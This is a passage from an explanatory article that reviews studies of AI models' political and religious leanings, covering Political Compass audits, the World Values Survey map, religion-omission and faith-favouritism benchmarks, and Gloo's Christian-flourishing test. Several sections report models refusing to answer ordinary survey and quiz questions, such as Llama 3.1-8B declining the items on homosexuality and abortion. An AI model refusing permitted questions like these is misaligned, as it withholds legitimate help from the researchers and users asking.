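| Authority | 6.8 towards authoritarian | 2.9 towards the right |
| Loyalty | 5.4 towards authoritarian | 1.8 towards the right |
| Purity | 4.8 towards authoritarian | 0.6 towards the right |
| Care | 3.7 towards libertarian | 5.8 towards the left |

Purity, which Ståhl's surveys called sanctity, is probably the closest of these values to religious teaching. It changed the social score less than authority did and barely changed the economic score. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measures what they associate with each value rather than how they answer by default. Even so, an authoritarian score seems to depend more on deference and group loyalty than on anything specifically religious.

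Some similar tests combine religion and tradition in a single statement. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) lists the statements in a quiz called 8 Values, including "Children should be educated in religious or traditional values." A devout parent and an atheist who is fond of national customs could both agree, and no scoring method could tell them apart from that answer.

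Surveys of voters can have equally mixed axes. The political scientist Lee Drutman mapped Americans who voted in 2016 on an economic axis and a social axis. The social axis combines moral issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage with attitudes towards immigrants, Muslims and Black Americans. An atheist who is hostile to immigration could score as more socially conservative than a churchgoer who welcomes it. A model's position on the social axis relative to these voters is therefore not a measure of its religiosity.

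### How shared questions create a correlation

Suppose a researcher measures secularity with four questions about religion. The researcher also measures social liberalism with a ten-item scale, consisting of the same four questions and six about personal liberty. Even if the answers to all ten questions were completely unrelated, the two scores would have a correlation of about 0.63. When the questions are unrelated, vary equally and count equally, the formula is

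correlation = k / √(n × m),

where n and m are the numbers of questions in the two scales and k is the number they share. Here it gives 4 / √(4 × 10), or 0.63. Squaring this, the researcher would report that secularity explains 40 percent of the variance in social liberalism, although the whole relationship comes from counting the same answers twice.

The same thing would happen with the Political Compass if a researcher scored the nine statements on religion and morals separately and compared the result with the full social score. On the same assumptions, the built-in correlation would be about 0.46. Comparing a model's answer about God with its position on the traditional-secular axis is the same kind of mistake, because the answer helps determine the position. Comparing the two Political Compass scores with each other avoids this problem, since no statement counts towards both. Overlap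 is harder to notice when two tests cover the same subject in different words, as when tests of religious and political attitudes each include a question on abortion.

A combined score can also hide large differences, as it did for the devout socialist and the atheist who wanted to abolish most taxes. Suppose two models take the ten-item scale, which gives one point for each progressive answer and counts secular answers to the religion items as progressive.

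| | Religion items (4) | Personal liberty items (6) | Total (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Model B | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Model A is entirely secular but gives the progressive answer on only half of the liberty questions. Model B gives the religious answer on three of the four religion questions and is as permissive as the scale allows on liberty. If a developer retrained model B to give secular answers on religion, its total would rise to 10. It would then appear more socially progressive in general, even though its answers on liberty had not changed.

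The tie also depends on how the evaluator weights the items. If religion and liberty each counted for half the score, model A would get 75 percent and model B 62.5 percent. Counting every item equally gives liberty more weight only because the scale's author wrote more questions about it.

Scores can correlate for reasons other than overlapping questions. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) adjusted the internal calculations of three small open models to push their answers along one axis of the World Values Survey map. The models' positions on the other axis often changed too, in a pattern resembling how the two axes correlate in people. Some of the correlation therefore seems to come from how these models represent values. Neither axis is economic, though, so the result is not evidence that making a model more secular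 would change its views on taxation.

### How precisely can a test place a model?

Even a well-designed scale is of little use if a model's answers change whenever someone rewords the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether this happens with the World Values Survey map. They put the map's ten indicators to 12 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under 30 versions of the instructions. The versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or a world citizen. They also ran one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

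The researchers then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. The noise is the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of the model's answers across repeated runs, plus the standard deviation across versions of the instructions. The signal is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. If a model's standard deviations are 0.3 across runs and 0.9 across versions, and the standard deviation of the models' averages is 1.5, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.5, or 0.8. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

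The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question, or 42 percent. Some questions were much noisier than others. On the traditional-secular axis, the median ratio was 0.00 for the autonomy index, 0.42 for respect for authority, 0.95 for the importance of God, 1.05 for national pride and 1.38 for abortion. A model's "secular" score was therefore steadiest on the questions about child-rearing and authority, while its answers about God were much less stable. The median ratio for the God question rose to 1.45 when the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own phrase.

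A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every version of the instructions, and AceGPT-7B, a model designed for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Such refusals are a serious problem for measuring moral traditionalism, because models are most likely to refuse the questions that would reveal it.

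The 42 percent figure needs some care because even slight noise produces a high ratio when the signal is small, as it is when all the models give nearly the same answer to a question. A ratio above 1 means that the test cannot reliably distinguish one model from the others, though it may still distinguish the model from a very religious country. The broad result was stable, since all ten models with a position landed in the self-expression half of the map under neutral instructions. The study supports rough statements about which part of the map a model is in, but not a claim that one model is slightly more secular than another.

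It is also unclear whose values these answers represent. The instructions told each model that it was a human being, often an average or typical one, so a model may have been guessing what most people would say. Daryani and colleagues use the same indicators but explicitly ask models to estimate how the population of a particular country would answer, then check the estimates against surveys. A model could do this very well for both Sweden and Pakistan, however secular or religious its own advice is.

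Political Compass scores also depend on how the quiz is given. Debevc and colleagues gave it to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. Random answers average out to the centre, so a small model that barely responds to the content of the statements can look moderate.

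### Do forced choices predict ordinary answers?

People ask a chatbot for help with an essay on taxation or advice about a divorce, but they rarely ask how strongly it agrees with a statement. A model that picks "agree" on a quiz may set out several views when it writes at length. If so, its score could be stable and still poorly predict what its users read.

Debevc and colleagues found some support for this worry. Scores changed systematically when models had to discuss a statement in their own words before choosing an answer. The researchers also assigned models political roles from different parts of the compass and gave them practical tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The roles had modest effects compared with those of the model's size and the group that the speech targeted. These effects also varied between tasks and datasets, so a position on the compass did not consistently lead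 to a particular bias.

Researchers use forced-choice tests because models often evade direct questions. Dang and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions as a person from a given country. Llama refused 10 percent of the time when the description of the person was brief and 30 percent when it was detailed. Qwen gave a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40 percent of its responses. The researchers therefore wrote 600 everyday two-option dilemmas about family, work and the law, and recorded the probability that a model gave to each option. All three models looked more secular and more self-expressive on the dilemmas than under direct questioning.

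To check whether the dilemmas measured the intended values, the researchers asked 65 people in Vietnam to answer both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. For six of the ten values, the two sets of answers were significantly related on at least one statistical test. This is reasonable evidence that some dilemmas measure what the survey does, at least in people. The other four values showed no significant relationship. The researchers also did not test whether a model's choices predict the advice it gives in conversation.

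Making a question more concrete can also change its subject. One example replaces a question about the importance of religion with one about a company's plan to swap religious holidays for ones employees choose. Opposing the plan is meant to count as the traditional answer. But a devout Hindu in a mostly Christian country might support it because she could take Diwali off instead of Easter. Her answer would count as secular even though her reasons were religious.

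## How do AI models treat religion?

A questionnaire that asks only about religion avoids the mixed axes of the cultural map and the Political Compass. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave two such questionnaires to models available in 2024, mostly small open ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral, plus the commercial GPT-4 Turbo. One was Pew's religious typology, a 16-question test that sorts people into seven groups from "Sunday Stalwarts" to "Solidly Secular". Most of the models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one landed in the most secular group. The researchers had expected secular answers because they thought the training text contained little religion.

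These results are mainly of historical interest, because developers have released several generations of models since. The typology also includes a question about how often a person attends services, and a model can only invent an answer. One model, Vicuna, scored near the middle of all ten scales on the second questionnaire, yet the typology classed it as a "Religion Resister".

More recent studies examine the advice that models write, measuring how often it mentions religion, whether it favours some faiths over others, and how well it fits the teaching of a particular faith. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

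### How often do models mention religion?

Wingate and colleagues, who coined the term omissive bias, put 150 questions to 27 models in a test called the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, published in May 2026. The questions concern ethics and personal life, and none refers to religion. Examples are "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" The researchers took 109 of the questions from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Universities and faith communities contributed the other 41, including 26 from Latter-day Saint sources.

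Each model answered each question once, without any background instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each answer for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader. An answer scored 1 if it contained even a passing mention and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models averaged close to 0.1, although xAI's Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often than the others.

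In one example, a user said they had made many mistakes in the past year and asked what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising to people and writing a short personal rulebook. It didn't mention repentance or confession, but it did include a "spiritual advisor" in a list of people to talk to. The judge still counted the answer as having no religion in it, though many readers would have scored it 1. Only about 340 of the 4,050 answers scored 1, so if the judge overlooked another 100 like this one, the true average would be about 0.11.

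Aligned AI (2026), a company that sells a chatbot, reported much higher figures for the same test. It announced that its product mentioned religion in 92 percent of answers, compared with 19 to 26 percent for other models. The company cautions that its evaluation and the published results came from separate runs and that scores vary with the judge. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures the leading models leave religion out of most answers.

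The advertisement also shows how easily a developer could exploit the score. A chatbot could get full marks by ending every reply with a suggestion to see a pastor. Wingate and colleagues say that they do not want more religion in every answer, but their scoring doesn't penalize mentioning it where it doesn't belong.

### Did people expect religion to come up?

The researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults to find out which omissions matter. Each participant rated ten questions from an initial set of 343 on whether an answer would contain some reference to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("maybe") and varied little by topic.

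The study comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), whose press release, *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), says that most respondents expected religious perspectives in the answers. That wording is strong, since the average response was "maybe". According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), people expected religion 45 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it 5 to 16 percent of the time.

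Across the 343 questions, the correlation between how much people expected religion to come up and how much the models referred to it was 0.257, so expectations account for about 7 percent of the variance in the models' references. This suggests that the models, which rarely mention religion overall, are also poor at picking out the questions where people expect it. But people's ratings stayed near "maybe" and the models' scores stayed near zero, and measures that vary so little can easily produce a low correlation.

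The 150 questions in the final test are a more serious problem, because the researchers chose them for having the largest mismatch between people and models. An average over such questions is bound to show a large gap. The models' average of 0.084 covers only the questions where they fell furthest short, and their average over all 343 was presumably higher.

The earlier filtering also favoured questions where religion was relevant. A model filtered about 1.2 million question-like passages from the ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-5 then filtered those that remained. Both were told to keep a question only if leaving out religion or spirituality would probably make a good answer incomplete. GPT-5 was also one of the 27 models tested. If it answered like most of the others, it could identify when religion belonged in an answer and still leave it out, which would make the omission a habit of style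 rather than a gap in knowledge.

The survey's wording may also have put religion in participants' minds, because the instructions described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious". Participants rated questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", and someone might expect a friend to mention God but prefer that a chatbot didn't. Participants also said what they expected rather than what they wanted.

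One of the test questions is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and listed the evidence. The researchers count this as an omission because the answer leaves out creation narratives and the dialogue between science and faith. Survey participants gave the question a fairly high rating, so the researchers applied their standard consistently. Still, many people would consider the answer complete, and anyone who cites the benchmark as proof of secular bias should be ready to defend this example.

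The researchers' religious ties are relevant to such judgments. As America Magazine (2026) notes, Baylor University is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic and Yeshiva is Jewish. The lead author works at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. One of the two funders, the B. H. Roberts Foundation, is named after a leader of that church, and one of the authors works there. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and the consortium has published its data. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models. They don't accuse developers of hostility to religion, and they suspect that the omission is a side effect of training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice.

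The paper's best-known claim is that models mention religion more readily in answers to abstract questions, such as those about death and truth, than in practical situations like grief. This claim appears in the abstract and conclusion, but it is doubtful because the results section reports relatively high scores for grief and relatively low scores for meaning and purpose. These sections use different category names, so they may describe different sets of questions. The finding that models mention religion at a low rate overall has much better support.

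The researchers asked participants for their party and their place on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, but did not analyse these answers, which are the most useful part of the survey for separating religion from politics. They charted expectations only by religiosity. More religious people expected more religion, and non-religious people still gave moderate ratings. Conservatives may also have expected more, either because more of them are religious or for some other reason. The researchers could use their existing data to find out which, by comparing liberals and conservatives who are equally religious.

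### Advice on changing religion

A model that seldom mentions religion might still treat all faiths alike when a user brings them up. A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested this with 20 models and 14 categories: 12 religions or denominations, plus atheism and agnosticism. A simulated user said they had belonged to one category all their life, felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers tried all 182 combinations of old and new category on every model, producing 3,640 answers.

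GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). As a check, six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of their consensus on 88 percent of them, which is good agreement for a small sample. But GPT-5.4's instructions described the task as detecting bias, and the human raters also had bias in mind, which may have made both more likely to find it.

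For each religion, the researchers then calculated

net preference = J − L,

where J is the average rating when a user wants to join the religion and L is the average when a user wants to leave it. Subtracting is necessary because some models are simply more encouraging than others. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while the other developers' models tended to encourage them. A model that encouraged everyone equally would have a net preference of zero for every religion.

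Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest average net preference across the 20 models. Jehovah's Witnesses ranked last, with atheism and agnosticism just above them. Every model favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The table compares two of the low-ranking categories with Catholicism.

| | Odds of encouraging a user to join | Odds of encouraging a user to leave |
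|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 67% lower than for Catholicism | 58% higher |
| Atheism | 17% lower | 103% higher |

Atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses therefore rank low for different reasons. Models discourage people from joining Jehovah's Witnesses. Models are nearly as supportive of someone becoming an atheist as of someone becoming a Catholic, but much more supportive of someone leaving atheism, which in 12 of the 13 cases means adopting a religion.

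As with atheism, models in the study supported both joining and leaving agnosticism, and supported leaving more. This probably explains why press reports contradict one another. Christianity Daily (2026) ran the headline *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*, but America Magazine lists agnostics among the groups that models somewhat disfavour, and Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, also puts agnosticism on the disfavoured side. If a model's support averaged 5 when users wanted to become agnostic and 5.5 when they wanted to stop, a reporter who looked only at joining would see encouragement, but the net preference would be −0.5.

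The religions involved accounted for 30.2 percent of the variance in ratings, and the model giving the advice accounted for 14.8 percent. Another 21.1 percent came from the interaction between the two, meaning that models differed in which religions they encouraged. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it, so models appear neutral towards Buddhism on average. The models did not broadly agree on whether to favour or disfavour nine of the 14 categories.

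Israelsen and colleagues infer that training after pretraining matters a great deal, because models that learned from similar text would otherwise behave more alike. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and developers' pretraining text also differs.

Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed model. It warned a Catholic drawn to Buddhism against "spiritual tourism" and recommended deeper Catholic practice, a response rated 2. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction might be what Christians call grace, a response rated 7.

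An uneven score can be fair. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant who was interested in Jehovah's Witnesses that the group shuns members who leave. A well-informed friend might do the same. Some religions do not accept converts, so a model has good reason to be less encouraging about joining them. Whether a warning is justified depends on whether it is true, which the ratings do not measure. CEFE-AI (2026) treats accuracy about religions and favouritism as separate questions in slides for an interfaith forum.

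### Does the favouritism follow party lines?

Neither a left-wing nor a right-wing bias fits the way AI models rank religious groups. Models with a general left-wing bias might favour groups whose American members mostly vote Democratic, but atheists and agnostics, who are overwhelmingly Democratic, rank near the bottom. Latter-day Saints are mostly Republican, and America Magazine lists them as somewhat disfavoured too. Catholics, who rank first, are divided between the parties. Jehovah's Witnesses rank last, which party leaning cannot explain because they abstain from politics as a matter of doctrine and generally don't vote.

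This test is rough because the United States has too few Bahá'ís and Sikhs for ordinary surveys to describe their politics well, and because a weak relation between ranking and party could go unnoticed with only 14 categories. But the ranking clearly does not follow party lines in either direction.

The ranking also gives reason to doubt that models are "godless". Eighteen of the 20 models in this study also took the omission test, where models rarely mentioned religion. Yet when a user asked directly about changing faith, most did not steer people towards unbelief. The exceptions include Grok 4.20, which favoured atheism and agnosticism as well as Catholicism, even though it had mentioned religion most often in the omission test. How often a model mentions religion therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether it prefers belief to unbelief.

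### Fit with Christian teaching

A third kind of test checks whether a model's answers agree with a particular faith. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other Christian organisations, runs one called the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it offers its own "guardrails" for AI models. In its December 2025 tests, only one model's score rose under Christian standards, and that model was fitted with Gloo's guardrails.

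*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models answer 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, finances and faith. Judge models score the answers twice, first against a general idea of human flourishing and then in the role of Christian experts. The questions are the same both times, so the drop from the first score to the second should reflect the change of standard.

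In one example, a user who never says they are Christian is struggling to forgive a close friend. An answer that recommends journaling, therapy and time does well by the general standard but badly by the Christian one. An answer that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer and talking to a pastor does better by the Christian standard.

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives June 2026 results for 36 models, all of which scored lower by the Christian standard. The average for questions about faith fell from 80 to 50, while the average for health fell only from 81 to 75. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 lost the least, falling from 82 to 78. Anthropic's models lost between 16 and 19 points, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19.

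Skytland and colleagues attribute the drop to "Procedural Secularism", which they define as avoiding theological commitments, putting individual autonomy first, and using the language of therapy or consensus. This definition combines religion with morals, since autonomy is a moral value that a devout person could hold. The questions also avoid culturally polarising topics, so a low score is not good evidence about a model's views on abortion or same-sex marriage.

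Some drop was almost inevitable, because the second judge applies criteria that the first doesn't. An answer written for a general audience would probably also lose points with a Muslim or Buddhist expert as the judge. Brown quotes Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims because general-purpose models often lacked the religious context to answer them accurately. Gloo's scores alone can't show whether models are secular or simply don't assume the user is Christian. This difference matters to a company with users around the world. An OpenAI analysis found that Islam accounted for 45 percent of religion-related requests to ChatGPT and Christianity for 34 percent, according to Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT's Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026).

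The scores are also less stable than the rankings suggest. GPT-5.2 scored 66 by the Christian standard in the December tests and 78 in June. The June report leaves GPT-5.2 off its list of models tested both times and doesn't explain the rise, though it acknowledges that the judge models may have changed between rounds. A change of judges could matter a good deal, since the 12-point rise is larger than most of the differences between developers.

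Models can often write from a Christian point of view when a user asks. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for an evangelical organisation and found that ethics scores changed significantly when a question included the words "according to Christianity". A low score on Gloo's test therefore describes a model's default behaviour, and a Christian user who states their faith may get quite different advice.

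### Which developer's models are the most secular?

The answer depends on the measure. The table shows which developers did best and worst by each test's own standard.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning religion in everyday advice | xAI (Grok 4.20) | Most others, close together |
| Treating faiths evenly | Anthropic and Meta | xAI (Grok 4.20) |
| Smallest drop under Gloo's Christian standard, June 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2) | Anthropic and Google |

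Anthropic's models are among the most even-handed between faiths but among the worst by Gloo's Christian standard. These results are compatible, because a model that avoids taking sides will score poorly on a test that rewards taking the Christian side. xAI's models were the most even-handed and did worst by Gloo's standard. Its older Grok 4 and 4.1 also had the largest drop of any models in Gloo's December tests, at 22 points, though Gloo did not test them again in June. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from their using different versions of each developer's models.

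Religious skew therefore takes at least three forms: omission, favouritism between faiths, and poor fit with one faith's teaching. Fixing one may not fix the others. If a developer trained a model to suggest "a priest, rabbi or imam" whenever it suggests a therapist, the model's omission score would improve. But the model might still discourage Catholics from becoming Buddhists, and Gloo's judges would probably still fault it for not citing scripture such as Ephesians. Anyone comparing religious skew with political skew has to specify which form of religious skew they mean, because the choice can reverse the developers' ranking.

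## Do the more secular models also lean further left?

Most of the AI models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 came out as secular and left of centre, but the evidence that the more secular models are also further left is weak. xAI's Grok is more traditional than its rivals and nearer the centre on economics, which fits the stereotype, but it is about as liberal as they are on social issues. Among 26 models with separate economic and cultural scores, the two scores are modestly correlated, and removing a single model can halve the correlation or raise it by more than half.

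### The Economist's two charts

In June 2026 The Economist published *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, which placed AI models on two charts. The first, the World Values Survey map, shows 25 models. The second has an economic and a social axis, and uses questions from a regular survey of American voters and a scoring method adapted from Lee Drutman's. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes the article at length.

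On the first chart, most models are in the secular and self-expressive corner, and some are further out than any country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT models are more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that a DeepSeek model is the most secular of all. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash are more self-expressive than Sweden, the highest-ranking country on that measure. On the second chart, most models lean left, and as a group they are much closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's.

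The first chart compares models with whole countries and the second compares them with American voters, so the study doesn't show which skew is larger. The answers it describes are also in English. Il Post mentions research in 38 languages, which found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

### Grok, DeepSeek and Talkie

Grok is the clearest exception on the first chart. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz (2026) calls it "a traditional independent". Accounts differ on how traditional it is. Why Evolution Is True describes it as more traditional than nearly all countries, while Il Post says that no model reflected the values of Latin America or Africa. Both could be right if Grok is as traditional as countries in those regions but much more self-expressive. Either way, it is less secular than its rivals, which is consistent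 with how relatively often it mentioned religion in the omission test.

The article describes the Grok models on the second chart as more centrist on economics but "socially just as liberal as the rest". On one question, Grok mostly agreed that very rich people usually deserve their success, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed.

Grok's political views differ from its rivals' mainly on economics. If religious and political skew formed one dimension, Grok's traditional position should show up most clearly in its social views, because religiosity among people is more closely tied to moral questions than to most other policies. Grok's social score is an average, however, and leaves out some disagreement with the other models. Grok joined them in supporting same-sex marriage, but it opposed teaching children that gender identity can differ from biological sex,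 and it alone denied that stricter gun control would make Americans safer.

Changes to Grok over time show a similar split. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because much about the model presumably stayed the same between versions. The results don't show whether Grok's views on religion also changed.

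According to Tunguz, two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, are at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis. A third, DeepSeek V3.2, is the only model that The Economist found to be socially conservative. So if R1 and V4 Flash also answered the voter questions, they were on the same side of the social axis despite being far apart on the secular one. V3.2 was also the only model that did not favour affirmative action for women and minorities, which is a question about race and sex discrimination rather than faith. Il Post, however, calls Grok 4.2 the most conservative model in the study, so which model is most conservative apparently depends on the axis.

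Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, shows how much the training text can matter. It answered that God is extremely important and that it was very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain, and it expressed stronger belief in law and order than any of the leading models. It was also the only model outside the self-expression half of the map. The old text seems to have made Talkie's answers more religious, patriotic and deferential to authority together, as one would expect from training on a whole period's writing. Talkie therefore can't show whether one of these traits leads to the others, and its answers on God and law and order don't indicate how it would answer questions about redistribution.

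### Economic and cultural scores for 26 models

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models on both economics and culture, which makes it possible to measure how closely the two are correlated. They gave each model three online political tests (the Political Compass, 8 Values and SapplyValues) ten times each. SapplyValues scores economics, authority and cultural progressivism separately. None of the tests has a religion axis, so the results bear on moral traditionalism more than on religiosity.

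All but one of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was on the left but slightly authoritarian. The table shows seven of the models, from furthest left to nearest the centre.

| Model | Economic score, Political Compass (negative is left) | Progressivism, SapplyValues (higher is more progressive) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | 7.4 |
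| GPT-5 mini | −5.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −4.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | 5.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Granite fit the idea of a single dimension, since the first is extreme on both measures and the second is moderate on both. Grok 4 does not fit, because it was the closest of the 26 models to the economic centre but the second most progressive. On SapplyValues' own economic scale, it was the only model to the right of centre. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o don't fit either, because nano is further left than GPT-4o but much less progressive.

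Across all 26 models, the correlation between the table's two columns is about 0.36, so each measure accounts for about 13 percent of the variance in the other. The correlation rises to 0.59 without Grok 4 and falls to 0.19 without Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also depends on the choice of test, and is 0.21 when both scores come from SapplyValues and 0.43 when both come from 8 Values. Even if the 26 models were a random sample of all possible models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 0.65.

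Sakhawat and colleagues' own chart shows a correlation of −0.02 between the same two measures. It appears to cover only seven models, each tested with ten versions of the instructions, so it is weaker evidence than the scores for all 26 models.

The study also helps clarify what "libertarian" means in reports about AI. Models with more libertarian social scores on the Political Compass also tended to score as more progressive on SapplyValues (a correlation of 0.64), but their social scores had almost no relation to the SapplyValues authority score (0.05). A "libertarian-left" model therefore probably gives culturally progressive and economically left-wing answers, which may not be anti-authority at all.

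### Newer Political Compass results

Audits of newer models find a similar lean. In July 2026, Unslop.run, a small lab that builds tools for detecting AI-written text, published results for 16 models, including Claude Fable, three versions of GPT and Grok 4.5. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method. Each model took the quiz 30 times in its standard form and 30 times with the statements reversed, so "the rich pay too much tax" became "the rich pay too little tax". The lab also shuffled the order of the questions. Fifteen models stayed well inside the libertarian-left quarter throughout.

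Grok 4.5 supported free markets in about half of its runs. In the other half, its answers were on the economic left, like those of the other models. Its answers were consistent within each run. Its average position was slightly left of centre, but it seldom took that position in any single run.

This may explain why another audit put Grok further right. The Blaze (2026) reports results from a Danish systems engineer who had each model take the quiz at least five times. Three versions of Grok, including 4.5, were on or to the right of the economic centre line, while most other models were on the libertarian left. An average of so few runs can easily mislead. If half of a model's runs come out right-wing, about 19% of five-run batches will contain at least four right-wing runs.

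Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all models on both economic and social issues, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate. For these two models, at least, the economic and social scores moved together.

The models all agreed on some of the moral questions. Bug's *AI modeli su ljevičari, uglavnom. Da, to se odnosi i na Groka* reports that every model in the Unslop audit, including Grok, supported adoption by same-sex couples. Unanimous answers tell us something about the models' shared outlook, but they can't show whether the more secular models are further left.

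The stability of the audits' scores also has limits. Unslop found that reversing the statements barely mattered, and in Sakhawat and colleagues' data, which model was tested accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in scores across ten versions of the instructions. But those versions were near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that phrasing could shift scores significantly. An audit may also be unable to score some models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

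### Political answers in the models' own words

The ranking changes when models can explain their answers. The Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 percent and presented both sides in the rest.

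Gemini models are among the furthest left on the Political Compass, and one of them is among the most self-expressive on The Economist's map. Yet Gemini was the most balanced in the Post's test. The versions differ, which could explain part of the contrast. But unlike the Post's test, the Political Compass accepts only agreement or disagreement, so a model gets no credit for giving both sides. Using Gemini to check whether more secular models lean further left could therefore produce opposite answers, depending on the test.

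The sixth model, Arya, comes from the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built the model "with Christian values and conservative principles." Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and it argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right, so the company's intentions didn't determine the model's politics. If Arya also favored religion, it would be a counterexample to the idea that religious and political skew lie on a single dimension. But the Post asked only about politics, and Gab's description doesn't establish how Arya treats religion.

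### Comparing models with groups of Americans

An earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models directly with religious and political groups. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from about 1,500 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys. Pew had data on how 60 groups of Americans answered, including groups defined by religion, religious attendance, party and ideology. For each question, the researchers measured how far the probability a model gave each answer was from the share of a group that chose it.

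Models trained only to predict text were closest to groups such as moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberals and to well-educated, high-income people, and tended to be closer to the non-religious too. The models generally matched the views of some groups poorly, including frequent churchgoers. These models are all obsolete now, but the study is an early source for the idea that training on human feedback makes models both more secular and more liberal.

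Liberals and non-religious people are overlapping groups, so a model's similarity to one partly reflects its similarity to the other. A model that reproduced the answers of American liberals exactly would probably also resemble non-religious Americans fairly closely. A researcher could separate the two similarities by comparing the model with religious liberals and non-religious conservatives.

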